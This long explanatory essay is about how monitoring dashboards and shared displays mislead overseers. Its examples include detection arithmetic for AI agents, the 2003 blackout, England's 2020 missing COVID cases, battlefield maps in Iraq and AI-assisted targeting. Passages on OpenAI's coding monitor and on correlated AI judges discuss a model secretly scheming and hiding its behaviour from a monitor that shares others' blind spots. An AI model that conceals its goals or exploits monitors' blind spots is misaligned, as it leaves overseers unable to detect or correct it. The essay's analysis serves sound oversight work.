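Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs in a month, and 100 of these are harmful. Records of 90 percent of the activity reach a monitor, so coverage (*c*) is 0.9. The monitor flags 80 percent of the harmful runs it examines, so recall (*r*) is 0.8. If harmful runs are equally common in covered and uncovered activity, the share that the company detects is

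*c × r = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72*

In other words, 90 of the 100 harmful runs reach the monitor, which flags 72 and misses 18. Nobody examines the other ten.

The company could measure both figures correctly and still be wrong about the 72 percent, because multiplying them assumes that harmful runs are as common in the uncovered tenth as elsewhere. If half of 100 harmful runs are in that tenth, only 50 reach the monitor, and it flags 40.

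| Where the harmful runs are | Reach the monitor | Detected | Examined but missed | Never examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 90 | 72 | 18 | 10 |
| Half in the uncovered tenth | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Three-quarters in the uncovered tenth | 25 | 20 | 5 | 75 |

Coverage is 90 percent and recall 80 percent in every row, so a dashboard that showed both would look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the overseer needs some idea of what the uncovered agents were doing. If they were running cyberattack tests with fewer protections than usual, as at OpenAI in July, the first row is probably too optimistic.

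### Updating on a quiet night

A hundred harmful runs a month is about three a night. Suppose the engineer thinks there are two equally likely possibilities: the agents never cause harm, or they average three harmful runs a night.

When harmful runs average three a night, the number still varies from night to night. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible number when events happen independently and at a steady average rate. For an average of *m*, the chance of no events is *e*⁻ᵐ, where *e* is about 2.718. With an average of three, about 5 percent of nights have no harmful runs and about 22 percent have exactly three.

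If the company detects 72 percent of harmful runs, an average of three leads to an average of 2.16 alerts (3 × 0.72). The number of alerts also follows a Poisson distribution, provided that each harmful run has the same independent chance of detection. The chance of a quiet night is therefore *e*⁻²·¹⁶, or about 11.5 percent. If the agents never cause harm, every night is quiet. (False alarms can be ignored here, because they don't change the answer if they are equally common in both cases.)

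Over 2,000 nights, 1,000 with each kind of agent, the harmless kind would produce 1,000 quiet nights, and the kind that causes an average of three harmful runs would produce about 115. The second kind would therefore account for about 10 percent of the 1,115 quiet nights, so a quiet night lowers the engineer's estimate that the agent is of that kind from 50 percent to about 10 percent.

If the company detects only 20 percent of harmful runs, as in the last row of the table above, it should expect an average of 0.6 alerts per night when harmful agents are present. About 55 percent of those nights would still be quiet. Of 1,549 quiet nights, 549, or about 35 percent, would be nights with harmful agents.

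| | 72% detected | 20% detected |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alerts if the agents are harmful | 2.16 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a quiet night if the agents are harmful | 11.5% | 55% |
| Chance that the agents are harmful, after a quiet night | 10% | 35% |
| Chance that at least one harmful run happened that night | 6% | 32% |

An engineer who assumes 72 percent detection when the real figure is 20 percent will be too confident, even if the arithmetic is right. The starting estimate also matters. Someone who was 90 percent sure that the agents were harmful should still think it about as likely as not after a night without alerts at 72 percent detection.

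Each additional quiet night adds evidence, as long as the monitor has an independent chance of detecting a problem that night. Even at 20 percent detection, ten quiet nights in a row would lower the 50 percent estimate to about 0.2 percent. But if the monitor has stopped working, the tenth night adds nothing to the first. If there is a 5 percent chance that the monitor has been broken from the start, no number of quiet nights can lower the estimate below about 5 percent, and the chance that the monitor is broken rises to nearly 10 percent. A long silence is then partly evidence of a broken monitor, so the engineer needs another way to check it, such as a planted test.

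### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003 a power failure spread across eight American states and part of Canada. *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* (Shepard, 2003) reports that 50 million people lost electricity. The failure began on the Ohio grid of a utility called FirstEnergy, where the control room operators didn't know their alarms had stopped working.

The official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, reports that the last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and FirstEnergy had no alarm to signal that the alarm system had failed. The rest of the system generally kept collecting accurate measurements, so the operators could have checked the grid screen by screen if they had known they needed to. Instead, they continued to believe the grid was in a satisfactory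 state because they had no alarms to the contrary.

At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, called about a line that had briefly switched itself off five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for this, and its operator dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant. But the missing entry was also a reason to suspect the alarms. Later, charts in the control room drew flat lines because the pens were repeating the last valid measurement, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

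FirstEnergy's system automatically paged the computer staff as its terminals and servers failed, but the staff did not tell the control room. At 15:08 they restarted the main server, and their checks showed every expected process running. But the alarm program was still frozen, and they didn't ask the operators whether alarms were coming through.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and failed. An operator told the computer staff about the alarm problem at 15:42, almost an hour and a half after the last valid alarm. One operator's log mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, but investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote the entry then or later.

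The alarm failure was only part of the cause. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the body that set the industry's reliability standards, warns against explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and blames decisions by people and organisations. FirstEnergy's alarms still worked when it lost a power plant at 13:31, but it did not study the effect of the loss. It had also let the trees grow too tall. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the investigators concluded that the company could have prevented the wider failure by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. With working alarms, the operators would have known much sooner that lines were failing, but they might still have hesitated to cut off their own customers.

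### Raising the alert threshold

A working alarm is little use if nobody understands it in time. MISO, the organisation that coordinated the region's grid, received alarms about FirstEnergy's circuit breakers, but its operators missed them. They could not click on an alarm to see which line the breaker belonged to, and had to look it up. Around 15:00, MISO's separate analysis of what might go wrong next also showed several hundred violations of safe limits. MISO did not discover that the first of the three lines had failed until it reviewed its breaker log that evening.

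The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force doesn't attribute the missed alarms to the number of warnings. But a long list of warnings takes time to work through, and people who keep finding that alarms are false or unimportant may stop responding properly, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The usual remedy is to raise the threshold for sending an alert.

Suppose the monitor in the first example gives each run a score from 0 to 1, and staff need ten minutes to check each alert. These made-up figures show what happens to the 90,000 runs it examines, 90 of them harmful:

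| Threshold | Alerts a month | Hours to check them | Alerts that are real | Harmful runs examined but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,879 | 313 | 4% | 9 |
| 0.8 | 522 | 87 | 14% | 18 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 15 | 50% | 45 |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 saves 72 hours of work a month. Half of the alerts are now real, so staff have more reason to take each one seriously. The higher threshold also adds 27 misses, which produce no alerts and so don't appear on the dashboard. A chart would show alerts falling by 83 percent even though the agents' behavior hadn't changed.

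The higher threshold may still be the right choice if staff have time to check only 300 alerts a month and pick them at random. They would find about 13 harmful runs at the lowest threshold, 41 at the middle one and all 45 at the highest. It would be better to keep the lower threshold and check the highest scores first. Staff would then find at least the same 45, and the dashboard could show how many alerts were left unchecked.

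### Missing cases in a believable total

In autumn 2020, England's daily count of COVID-19 cases omitted thousands of positive tests without looking obviously wrong. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) says 15,841 cases from 25 September to 2 October were missing from the reported figures. According to a news agency report in the Strathspey Herald, a spreadsheet had reached its maximum size, which stopped an automated process from adding new names.

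The missing cases averaged almost 2,000 a day, and most were from the last few days of the period. The published count for the whole UK was still near 7,000 a day towards the end of that week, according to Digital Health's *Investigation launched after IT error misses thousands of Covid-19 cases*. A count of zero would have raised questions at once, but 7,000 seemed plausible.

Public Health England discovered the fault on the night of Friday 2 October. Until then, officials had been following the epidemic on dashboards that lacked these cases, and had made decisions about local restrictions that week. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told Parliament three days later, on the Monday, that both the internal and the public dashboards had been affected. He also said in *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments* that the Chief Medical Officer's assessment of the epidemic had "not substantially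 changed" and that the missing cases had not affected the basis for the local decisions, although the government was judging its own decisions here.

The Office for National Statistics (2020) ran an infection survey that did not rely on the faulty file transfer. It estimated about 17,200 new infections a day in England between 25 September and 1 October, and found that infections had risen rapidly in recent weeks. Officials could therefore see that the epidemic was growing, but the survey would not have shown them that cases were missing. Its estimate was normally well above the official count because many infected people never took a test, and its margin of uncertainty, from 13,800 to 22,900, was several times the number of cases missing each day.

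Hancock also said the missing cases were "essentially evenly spread", according to City AM's *Matt Hancock*. If so, officials could still tell which regions were worst even though the counts were too low everywhere, and that ranking may have been enough for most of that week's decisions. BBC analysis found that the North West's cases for the week to 1 October rose by 92.6 percent after the correction, although this included some results that had arrived later.

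Contact tracers needed the names of the people who had tested positive, so it did not help them that the missing records were evenly spread. The people in those records received their results on time, but the tracers did not receive the records and could not warn, for example, someone who had sat next to one of those people on a bus.

The correction then distorted the figures in the other direction. A note on the government's dashboard warned that the totals for 3 and 4 October were "artificially high" because they included the late cases. Anyone who looked only at the curve would have seen a false jump in cases.

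### What an average can hide

The delay to contact tracing had a limited effect on health overall. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event …*, compared about 15,000 of the affected cases with about 44,000 others from the same period. Tracing took six days on average for the affected cases and three for the others. The researchers found no overall difference in how often contacts became infected, and no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths.

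The people most exposed to the delay were the contacts of people whom the original cases had infected, and those outside the household did seem to fare worse. Among them, 7.9 percent became infected in the delayed group, compared with 5.9 percent in the other. Household contacts, who made up more than 70 percent of all contacts, showed no such increase, so the overall rate barely changed. The difference is fairly uncertain because the tracers never reached many of the contacts.

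Averages obscure rare events even more than they obscure small groups. If a dashboard shows an average loss of $20 per run across 100,000 runs, every run may have wasted $20 of computing, or one may have destroyed $2 million worth of customer data. Engineers often add the 99th percentile, the value that only the worst 1 percent of cases exceed. But 1 percent of 100,000 runs is 1,000 runs, so one huge loss would not show up there either. Displaying the largest single loss would reveal it, if the company had recorded that loss correctly.

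Recall is also an average. Suppose that of the 90 harmful runs that reach the monitor in the first example, 85 are minor and five are severe. If the monitor flags 72 of the minor ones and none of the severe ones, its recall is still 80 percent. A month without severe alerts would then be no evidence that nothing severe had happened.

OpenAI's early results raise the same question. AI News reports that the company's coding monitor sent roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in about five months, many of them caused by OpenAI's own tests. It sent none at the highest level, which is for rare, high-stakes behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

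Suppose the monitor had examined 30 million sessions, nearly all of the coding traffic. If the expected number of top-level alerts had been three, the chance of seeing none would have been about 5 percent, so statisticians often treat three as a reasonable upper limit after a count of zero. That limit is for detectable cases, and it equals one in 10 million sessions. To get a limit for all cases, OpenAI would have to divide by the monitor's recall for scheming, which is the share of scheming cases it detects. The limit would be about four cases if recall were 80 percent, but 300 if it were 1 percent.

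OpenAI did not know what share of scheming its monitor would catch, and a scheming model would have a reason to hide what it was doing. The count of zero is strong evidence against frequent, obvious scheming in that traffic, but much weaker evidence against well-hidden scheming.

### Several monitors with the same blind spot

A company might try to fill such gaps with a second monitor. If each monitor misses 20 percent of harmful runs and their misses are unrelated, only 4 percent of harmful runs will get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But if the same runs are hard for both to detect, the second monitor adds much less.

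Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two AI checkers accept the same false claim:

*shared misses = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two checkers' miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if their misses are unrelated. The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second adds the overlap that arises because both checkers find the same cases hard. With miss rates of 10 and 5 percent, both checkers miss 0.5 percent of cases if *ρ* is zero, and 5 percent if the other checker also misses everything the better one misses.

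If two monitors each miss 20 percent of harmful runs and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will miss 8.8 percent of those runs, more than double the 4 percent expected if their errors were unrelated. Of the 90 harmful runs they examine, both would miss about eight, still far fewer than the 18 that one monitor alone would miss.

Buying the second monitor from a different developer may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five sets of true and false claims, using probes to read the models' activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared misses fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, shared misses rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Each monitor's accuracy mattered at least as much as whether the two came from the same family.

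They also found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without knowing the right answers. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look consistent, so the method gives only a minimum for shared errors.

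Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, both from 2026, each estimate how many independent judges a panel of AI judges is worth. For *k* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ*, the usual formula is

*effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)*

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were unrelated. At that correlation, even 1,000 judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the correlation was lower, and ten judges were worth about 3.5. A dashboard that reports "cleared by nine monitors" could therefore make a run look much safer than the evidence justifies.

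The trend may be unfavourable too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. A second model's opinion therefore adds less than it would if the models' errors were unrelated, although pairs of more capable models don't necessarily miss more overall, because each model makes fewer mistakes.

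How a company combines its monitors' verdicts also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer, so they often outvoted a model that was right. A company that sends an alert only when most of its monitors agree could ignore correct warnings in the same way. Sending an alert whenever any monitor flags a problem would catch more real problems, but it would also give the engineer more false alarms to check.

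## Network-centric warfare: shared maps that showed some forces and missed others

An area with no enemy symbols on a military map may be empty, or it may contain enemy forces that no one has reported. A night with no alerts on a monitoring dashboard is ambiguous in the same way. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders followed thousands of their own vehicles on digital maps, while some of their front-line units didn't know where Iraqi forces were until they met them. The maps were part of an ambitious theory called network-centric warfare.

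### From network to victory

The theory's best-known statement is *Network centric warfare* (1999) by Alberts, Garstka and Stein. They define it as a way to gain combat power by "networking sensors, decision makers, and shooters to achieve shared awareness", in the words quoted by Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Network-centric warfare 21st century*. In 2001 the Pentagon gave Congress a longer version, which AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, summarises roughly as follows:

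1. A well-networked force shares more information.
2. Sharing improves the information and gives units a shared awareness of the situation.
3. Shared awareness lets units coordinate among themselves and lets commanders act faster.
4. The force becomes dramatically more effective.

The main tool for the second step is the common operational picture, a map that many units and headquarters see at once. Blue symbols usually mark friendly forces, and red ones mark known or suspected enemies. "Shared awareness" can mean that everyone has the same picture or that the picture is right, and a network helps more directly with the first. If ten headquarters receive the same mistaken red symbol, their agreement adds no evidence that the symbol is right.

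According to MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004), supporters of network-centric warfare hoped that 17-ton troop carriers could largely replace 64-ton tanks, because crews with an accurate shared map would know where the enemy was and could avoid heavy fire. Stuart Johnson of the National Defense University warned that if the network failed, the army would have smaller vehicles that were easier to destroy.

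### Vehicles that reported their own position

Blue Force Tracking mapped friendly vehicles. Each equipped vehicle broadcast its GPS position and an identifying code, and commanders in Qatar followed the vehicles on a large plasma screen. At least 2,500 vehicles had the equipment, but about 10,000 crossed into Iraq from Kuwait. Even the map of friendly forces may therefore have left out most vehicles, although one tracked vehicle could show where a whole unit was.

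The equipment also carried text messages by satellite. When units drove beyond the range of their radios, headquarters sometimes used these messages to send them orders.

Colonel David Perkins, who commanded a brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division, found the tracking valuable on 2 April 2003. *On Point*, the U.S. Army's history of the invasion, describes how Perkins turned most of the brigade around when the route east of Karbala proved too difficult. At one point its units were on four separate routes, and all were in contact with the enemy. Perkins could follow each unit on the map and calculate when it would arrive. This supports the theory as it applies to friendly forces, because a commander with better information could coordinate a scattered brigade on the move.

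Iraqi tanks did not broadcast their positions to the Americans, so someone had to detect each one, identify it, report it and correct the map when it moved. Radar aircraft called JSTARS could detect moving vehicles over a wide area but could not show whose they were. On 1 April, staff at V Corps, the headquarters above the 3rd Infantry Division, interpreted a JSTARS report as a large number of enemy vehicles near a lake west of Karbala. Attack helicopters sent to look found no large formation, and the Army's historians think there probably wasn't one. That evening the radar detected many vehicles leaving the city of Al Kut. Aircraft found that most were civilian, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *With the 1st Marine Division in Iraq, 2003*.

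Maps at different headquarters did not always agree either. Before the attack through the Karbala Gap, a narrow passage on the way to Baghdad, a brigade intelligence officer compared the enemy positions on three headquarters' maps. One showed two battalions in the gap. Another showed one in the west and two east of the Euphrates. The third showed one near its garrison and listed two as "unlocated". That label gave a commander no target, but it was a useful reminder that two battalions had yet to be found.

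### Information that stayed at headquarters

Commanders in Qatar and Kuwait had 42 times the bandwidth of their predecessors in the 1991 Gulf War. MIT Technology Review reports that they sometimes received more sensor data than they could process and had to stop accepting some of it. They also struggled to send information forward. Images travelled through microwave relays that had to be stationary and within sight of one another, while the units that needed the images were advancing quickly north.

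One brigade intelligence officer told researchers at RAND, a think tank, that the unit lost every link except satellite tracking whenever it moved. When it stopped to download intelligence, its computer system could lock up for 10 to 12 hours. In three cases, Iraqis attacked American vehicles that had stopped to receive data on Iraqi positions, and some crews turned the system off.

Walter Perry of RAND called the result a "digital divide". He found that division headquarters and above had a view of the battlefield that met their needs, while front-line commanders all complained of "terrible situational awareness". The Marines' review found that commanders in their lead division could not download new aerial photographs at any point in the war. The Army's history gives a less positive account of the higher headquarters than Perry does. It describes a division and corps that were still unsure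 of the enemy's intentions as they closed in on Baghdad.

Some of the gaps had simpler causes, such as a lack of communications between units. On 23 March an intelligence chief in the 101st Airborne Division wrote an email warning that the Iraqis might trap the 3rd Infantry Division in the Karbala Gap under rocket fire. The chief could not communicate with that division, and neither could its liaison officer in the 101st's command post.

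### The night at Objective Peach

On 2 April, Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's tank battalion had to capture a bridge over the Euphrates, about 30 kilometres southwest of Baghdad, that the Army called Objective Peach. Marcone considered it the most important ground in the war after Baghdad, but nobody could say which Iraqi units were defending it. The battalion seized the bridge after an assault by boat under a smokescreen, although the Iraqis damaged part of it.

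Perkins's brigade was behind schedule. Marcone learned that the brigade would not arrive until morning and that the troops at the bridge would have to hold it overnight.

That evening Marcone also received a warning that an Iraqi commando brigade was coming from the direction of Baghdad's airport to retake the bridge. In Frontline's interview *lt. col. ernest 'rock' marcone*, he called this the best piece of intelligence of the war. Two companies of infantry and armour took up positions to the north, where the ground suited an attack on foot. A tank company covered the eastern road, the best approach for armour.

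At about 3 a.m. tanks from the 10th Brigade of the Republican Guard's Medina Division approached from the east. The warning had not covered them. The commandos attacked from the north, as predicted, but the two brigades failed to coordinate. Ten American tanks and four Bradley fighting vehicles held the eastern road while artillery and aircraft struck the column behind the leading Iraqi vehicles. By 5.30 a.m. the Americans had destroyed the 10th Brigade. Marcone said they had not realised during the fighting how big the opposing force was.

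Marcone is the main source for both of the detailed accounts, yet they differ considerably:

| | Frontline, February 2004 | MIT Technology Review, November 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | One commando brigade | One brigade |
| Iraqi force | Two brigades | Three brigades |
| Iraqi tanks | 15 | 25–30 |
| Iraqi armoured personnel carriers | 30–40 | 70–80 |
| Iraqi soldiers | Not given | 5,000–10,000 |
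| Direction of attack | East and north | Three directions |

The lower figures may cover only part of the attack, and neither account includes Iraqi records that could settle the question. The size of the American force is also uncertain. MIT Technology Review gives 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 Bradleys, while Marcone told Frontline that a second battalion held the southern part of the bridgehead. Even by the lower figures for the attack, the warning left out an armoured brigade.

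It is less clear what higher headquarters knew. Marcone said someone above him may have had the information. According to the Army's history, V Corps judged on 3 April that the Medina Division was down to three combat battalions, and knew that a brigade from another division was moving to support them south of Baghdad. This does not show that anyone knew the 10th Brigade was heading for the bridge, and the assessment may date from after the battle.

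MIT Technology Review attributes the American victory to better training, firepower and equipment, air support, and poor Iraqi tactics. Marcone's decision to defend the eastern road without a specific warning about it also helped. The victory is therefore weak evidence for the theory, since the battalion fought effectively without the awareness the network was supposed to provide.

### Blank space on a detailed map

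When a map shows friendly forces precisely, officers can easily misread a gap in its picture of the enemy. Suppose an officer thinks a square has a 50 percent chance of holding a friendly unit and a separate 50 percent chance of holding an enemy unit, then sees that the square is blank on the map. If the map misses 1 percent of friendly units, the chance of a friendly unit there falls to about 1 percent. If it misses 60 percent of enemy units, the chance of an enemy unit there falls only to about 38 percent.

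An officer who has seen the map's blue symbols mark friendly vehicles accurately all day may be just as confident that an area without red symbols contains no enemy forces. Better tracking of friendly vehicles could make this mistake more likely, because it increases trust in the map without improving its detection of the enemy. This is a plausible explanation of how such maps could mislead, but the histories of Iraq do not measure how often it happened.

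An area on the map can also be blank because a careful search found no enemy there. On 1 April, V Corps sent an air cavalry squadron to look for Iraqi forces in the desert to the west. The squadron ran low on fuel and turned back before reaching its planned limit, but it met no enemy in the area it covered. The corps commander then had good reason to think that no large force threatened that side, but a map that marked only units would have shown the same empty desert before and after the search.

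### Where the network helped

The Pentagon could point to successes. During a sandstorm in late March 2003, a radar aircraft detected a Republican Guard unit moving near American troops, and bombers attacked it with satellite-guided bombs. Art Cebrowski, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, said that on more than half of the war's air sorties, pilots took off without assigned targets and received them in flight. In earlier wars, hours could pass between identifying a target and attacking it.

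Defenders of the theory also argued that Iraq had not tested it properly, because information still had to go up to commanders and back down. They preferred the example of Afghanistan in 2001. John Arquilla of the Naval Postgraduate School described a pilot who noticed flashing lights in the mountains and radioed a soldier who managed a shared web page for special forces. A nearby team went to look and identified a convoy of Taliban fighters. A Navy aircraft bombed the convoy within minutes.

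Sending information directly between units would probably have helped Marcone, but only if someone else had detected the 10th Brigade. The successes are also individual cases, mostly chosen by people who favoured the theory, and none is compared with a similar force that lacked the network. They show that networks can speed up attacks on known targets. In the Afghan case, a team also checked what the lights were before anyone dropped a bomb.

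### Who was overconfident in Iraq

The reports from front-line units document missing information rather than false confidence, because commanders who complained about their poor awareness knew it was poor. The Marines' review likewise describes photographs that did not arrive and doesn't mention officers who believed they had them.

Some evidence of overconfidence appears elsewhere. General Conway, who commanded the Marine force, recalled in the U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in Iraq, 2003* that intelligence had described Iraqi soldiers as "just waiting to capitulate". The Army's history says the assumption that the Iraqis would not fight was wrong. Even a perfect map of vehicles could not have corrected this mistaken forecast of the enemy's intentions.

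HistoryNet reports that Major General Buford Blount, who commanded the 3rd Infantry Division, took weak resistance before Objective Peach as a sign that the Iraqis were reeling. Blount cancelled a 12-hour rest for the brigade that included Marcone's battalion. According to the Army's history, Blount and the corps commander weighed what they did not know against the value of keeping the Iraqis off balance, so the decision may not have been overconfident. Their speed does seem to have kept the Iraqis off balance.

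Accounts differ on how confident Marcone himself was. Weapons and Warfare's *Objective Peach* says that he took small evening attacks to mean that the Iraqis could not mount a major threat. That is hard to reconcile with the careful defence he described to Frontline.

General Tommy Franks, who led the invasion, wrote in his 2004 memoir that the technology promised commanders an "Olympian perspective" like that of Homer's gods, as quoted in *The Critical Networks Are Social*, an article reposted by DMZ Hawaii. But his praise for the technology's promise, written after the invasion, does not show that he misread a particular map during it.

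### Friendly aircraft that looked like missiles

A detailed display can also be wrong. Patriot is an American system that shoots down incoming missiles. Its computers classify what its radar detects and show the results to its crew as icons on a screen, according to a later MIT Technology Review article. Patriot also sends aircraft a coded signal asking them to identify themselves. A friendly aircraft with faulty equipment may give no valid answer, just as an enemy aircraft would.

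In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The system had classified one as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying the F/A-18 back to a carrier on 2 April, The Register (2004) reports. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

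The board's task force found that the identification equipment had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes an Army briefing that also says the problem was already known and recommends operating the batteries manually. The batteries had weak links to other radar systems and sometimes to their own battalion headquarters. Their crews had learned to trust largely automatic software, which would make sense under a heavy missile attack, when people might respond too slowly.

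In Iraq, by contrast, the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of the missile icons would have been wrong, even though the software had classified 99.99 percent of friendly sorties correctly.

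The task force also warned that people tend to assume "data are routinely communicated from one system to the other", which it thought the armed forces were a long way from achieving. This is fairly direct evidence that people overestimated how complete their shared picture was. The evidence about the crews is weaker, because their training to trust the software does not show how confident they were when they fired. The task force said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

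Patriot also did its main job well, hitting at least eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among allied forces. A spokesman for Raytheon, the manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the board's report confirmed the system had performed as designed. That is compatible with the board's criticism, which was partly about the design. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new displays and training. A decade after the invasion, DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, still judged the training inadequate for complex engagements.

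### A school listed as a military site

A display can also be wrong because its data is old. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Air Force Times cites UN and Iranian officials who counted at least 168 dead.

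By 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. Egypt Independent (2026) reports that, according to members of Congress, an officer submitted an initial version in April but US Central Command, which oversees operations in the region, held on to it. A UN fact-finding mission, which published its conclusions in September, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack and had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Most of what is known about the American decisions comes from unnamed officials who spoke to the press.

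According to Bloomberg's account, as relayed by Torpey (2026) in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, an old database entry listed the compound as a military site. Walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noted changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

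Staff later entered the site into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps choose targets. The system recommended it as a target for the first day. A letter from Senator Tim Kaine's office (2026) refers to the school's place on "lists of verified targets". A "verified" label needs a date, because a check that was correct before the walls went up is weak evidence about the building ten years later. The same problem could arise if a dashboard still listed an AI agent as "read-only" after an engineer had given it permission to delete files.

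According to Torpey, some users expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is not clear why. If they did, this case comes closest of all these cases to false confidence in a combined display, because those users would have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that a record was sound. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

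Other reports suggest that some people were warned. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence. CNN reports that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. Commanders who did this made the mistake of going ahead even though they knew the data was old. Both accounts could be true of different people. A clearer display would help staff who wrongly assumed that Maven checked the age of records, but commanders who overrode the existing warnings might have overridden a clearer one too.

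The pace of the attack left little time for checks. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it once had. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site before the strike. Larry Lewis, who briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot's performance in Iraq and later advised the government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warned that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies existing military tasks.

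Since the strike, Palantir has added features that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies already. Users now have more reason to expect a warning about an old record, but how much they can infer from the absence of a warning depends on the share of problems the features catch.

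## How people judge whether the information in front of them is complete

Some users of Maven reportedly expected it to flag outdated records, but press reports cannot show how sure they were. Psychologists have tested similar expectations with simpler material by giving people a list of possible problems and asking how many are missing.

### Reasons why a car won't start

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They gave college students a fault tree (a branching diagram of the ways something can fail) showing why a car might not start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief), each with its own list of causes, and a seventh labelled "All Other Problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed because the car wouldn't start, and divided the delays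 among the branches.

Ninety-three people saw the full diagram. Another 29 saw a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw a version without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions told everyone that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

People who saw the full diagram put 7.8 delays under "other" and 39 under starting, ignition and mischief combined. If people who saw the diagram without those three branches had noticed what was missing, they should have moved those 39 delays to "other", bringing it to about 46.8, but they put an average of 14 there.

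The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. Thirteen saw the full diagram and 16 saw a shortened one.

| Group and missing branches | "Other" on the full diagram | Expected on the short one | Actual answer | Share of the expected rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 | 28% |
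| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics "almost as insensitive" as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, since on the same short diagram the mechanics made about two-fifths of the necessary adjustment and the students about a sixth. But the groups were small, and the mechanics still missed more than half of the adjustment.

The experiment shows that people with presumably similar knowledge gave very different answers depending on what the diagram listed. It doesn't show who was right about cars, because the expected figures come from other participants' estimates, not from garage records.

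A second study found the same effect. More worryingly, leaving branches out of the diagram also lowered people's estimates of how often cars fail to start, counting all causes.

The same mistake could badly mislead an overseer. Suppose a company's agents caused 100 problems last month, but the dashboard showed only 53 because the other 47 came from sources it didn't cover. If the overseer assumes, like the first group of students, that 14 percent of all problems are out of view, they will estimate a total of about 62 (53 ÷ 0.86). They will then think about nine problems are hidden, when the actual number is 47.

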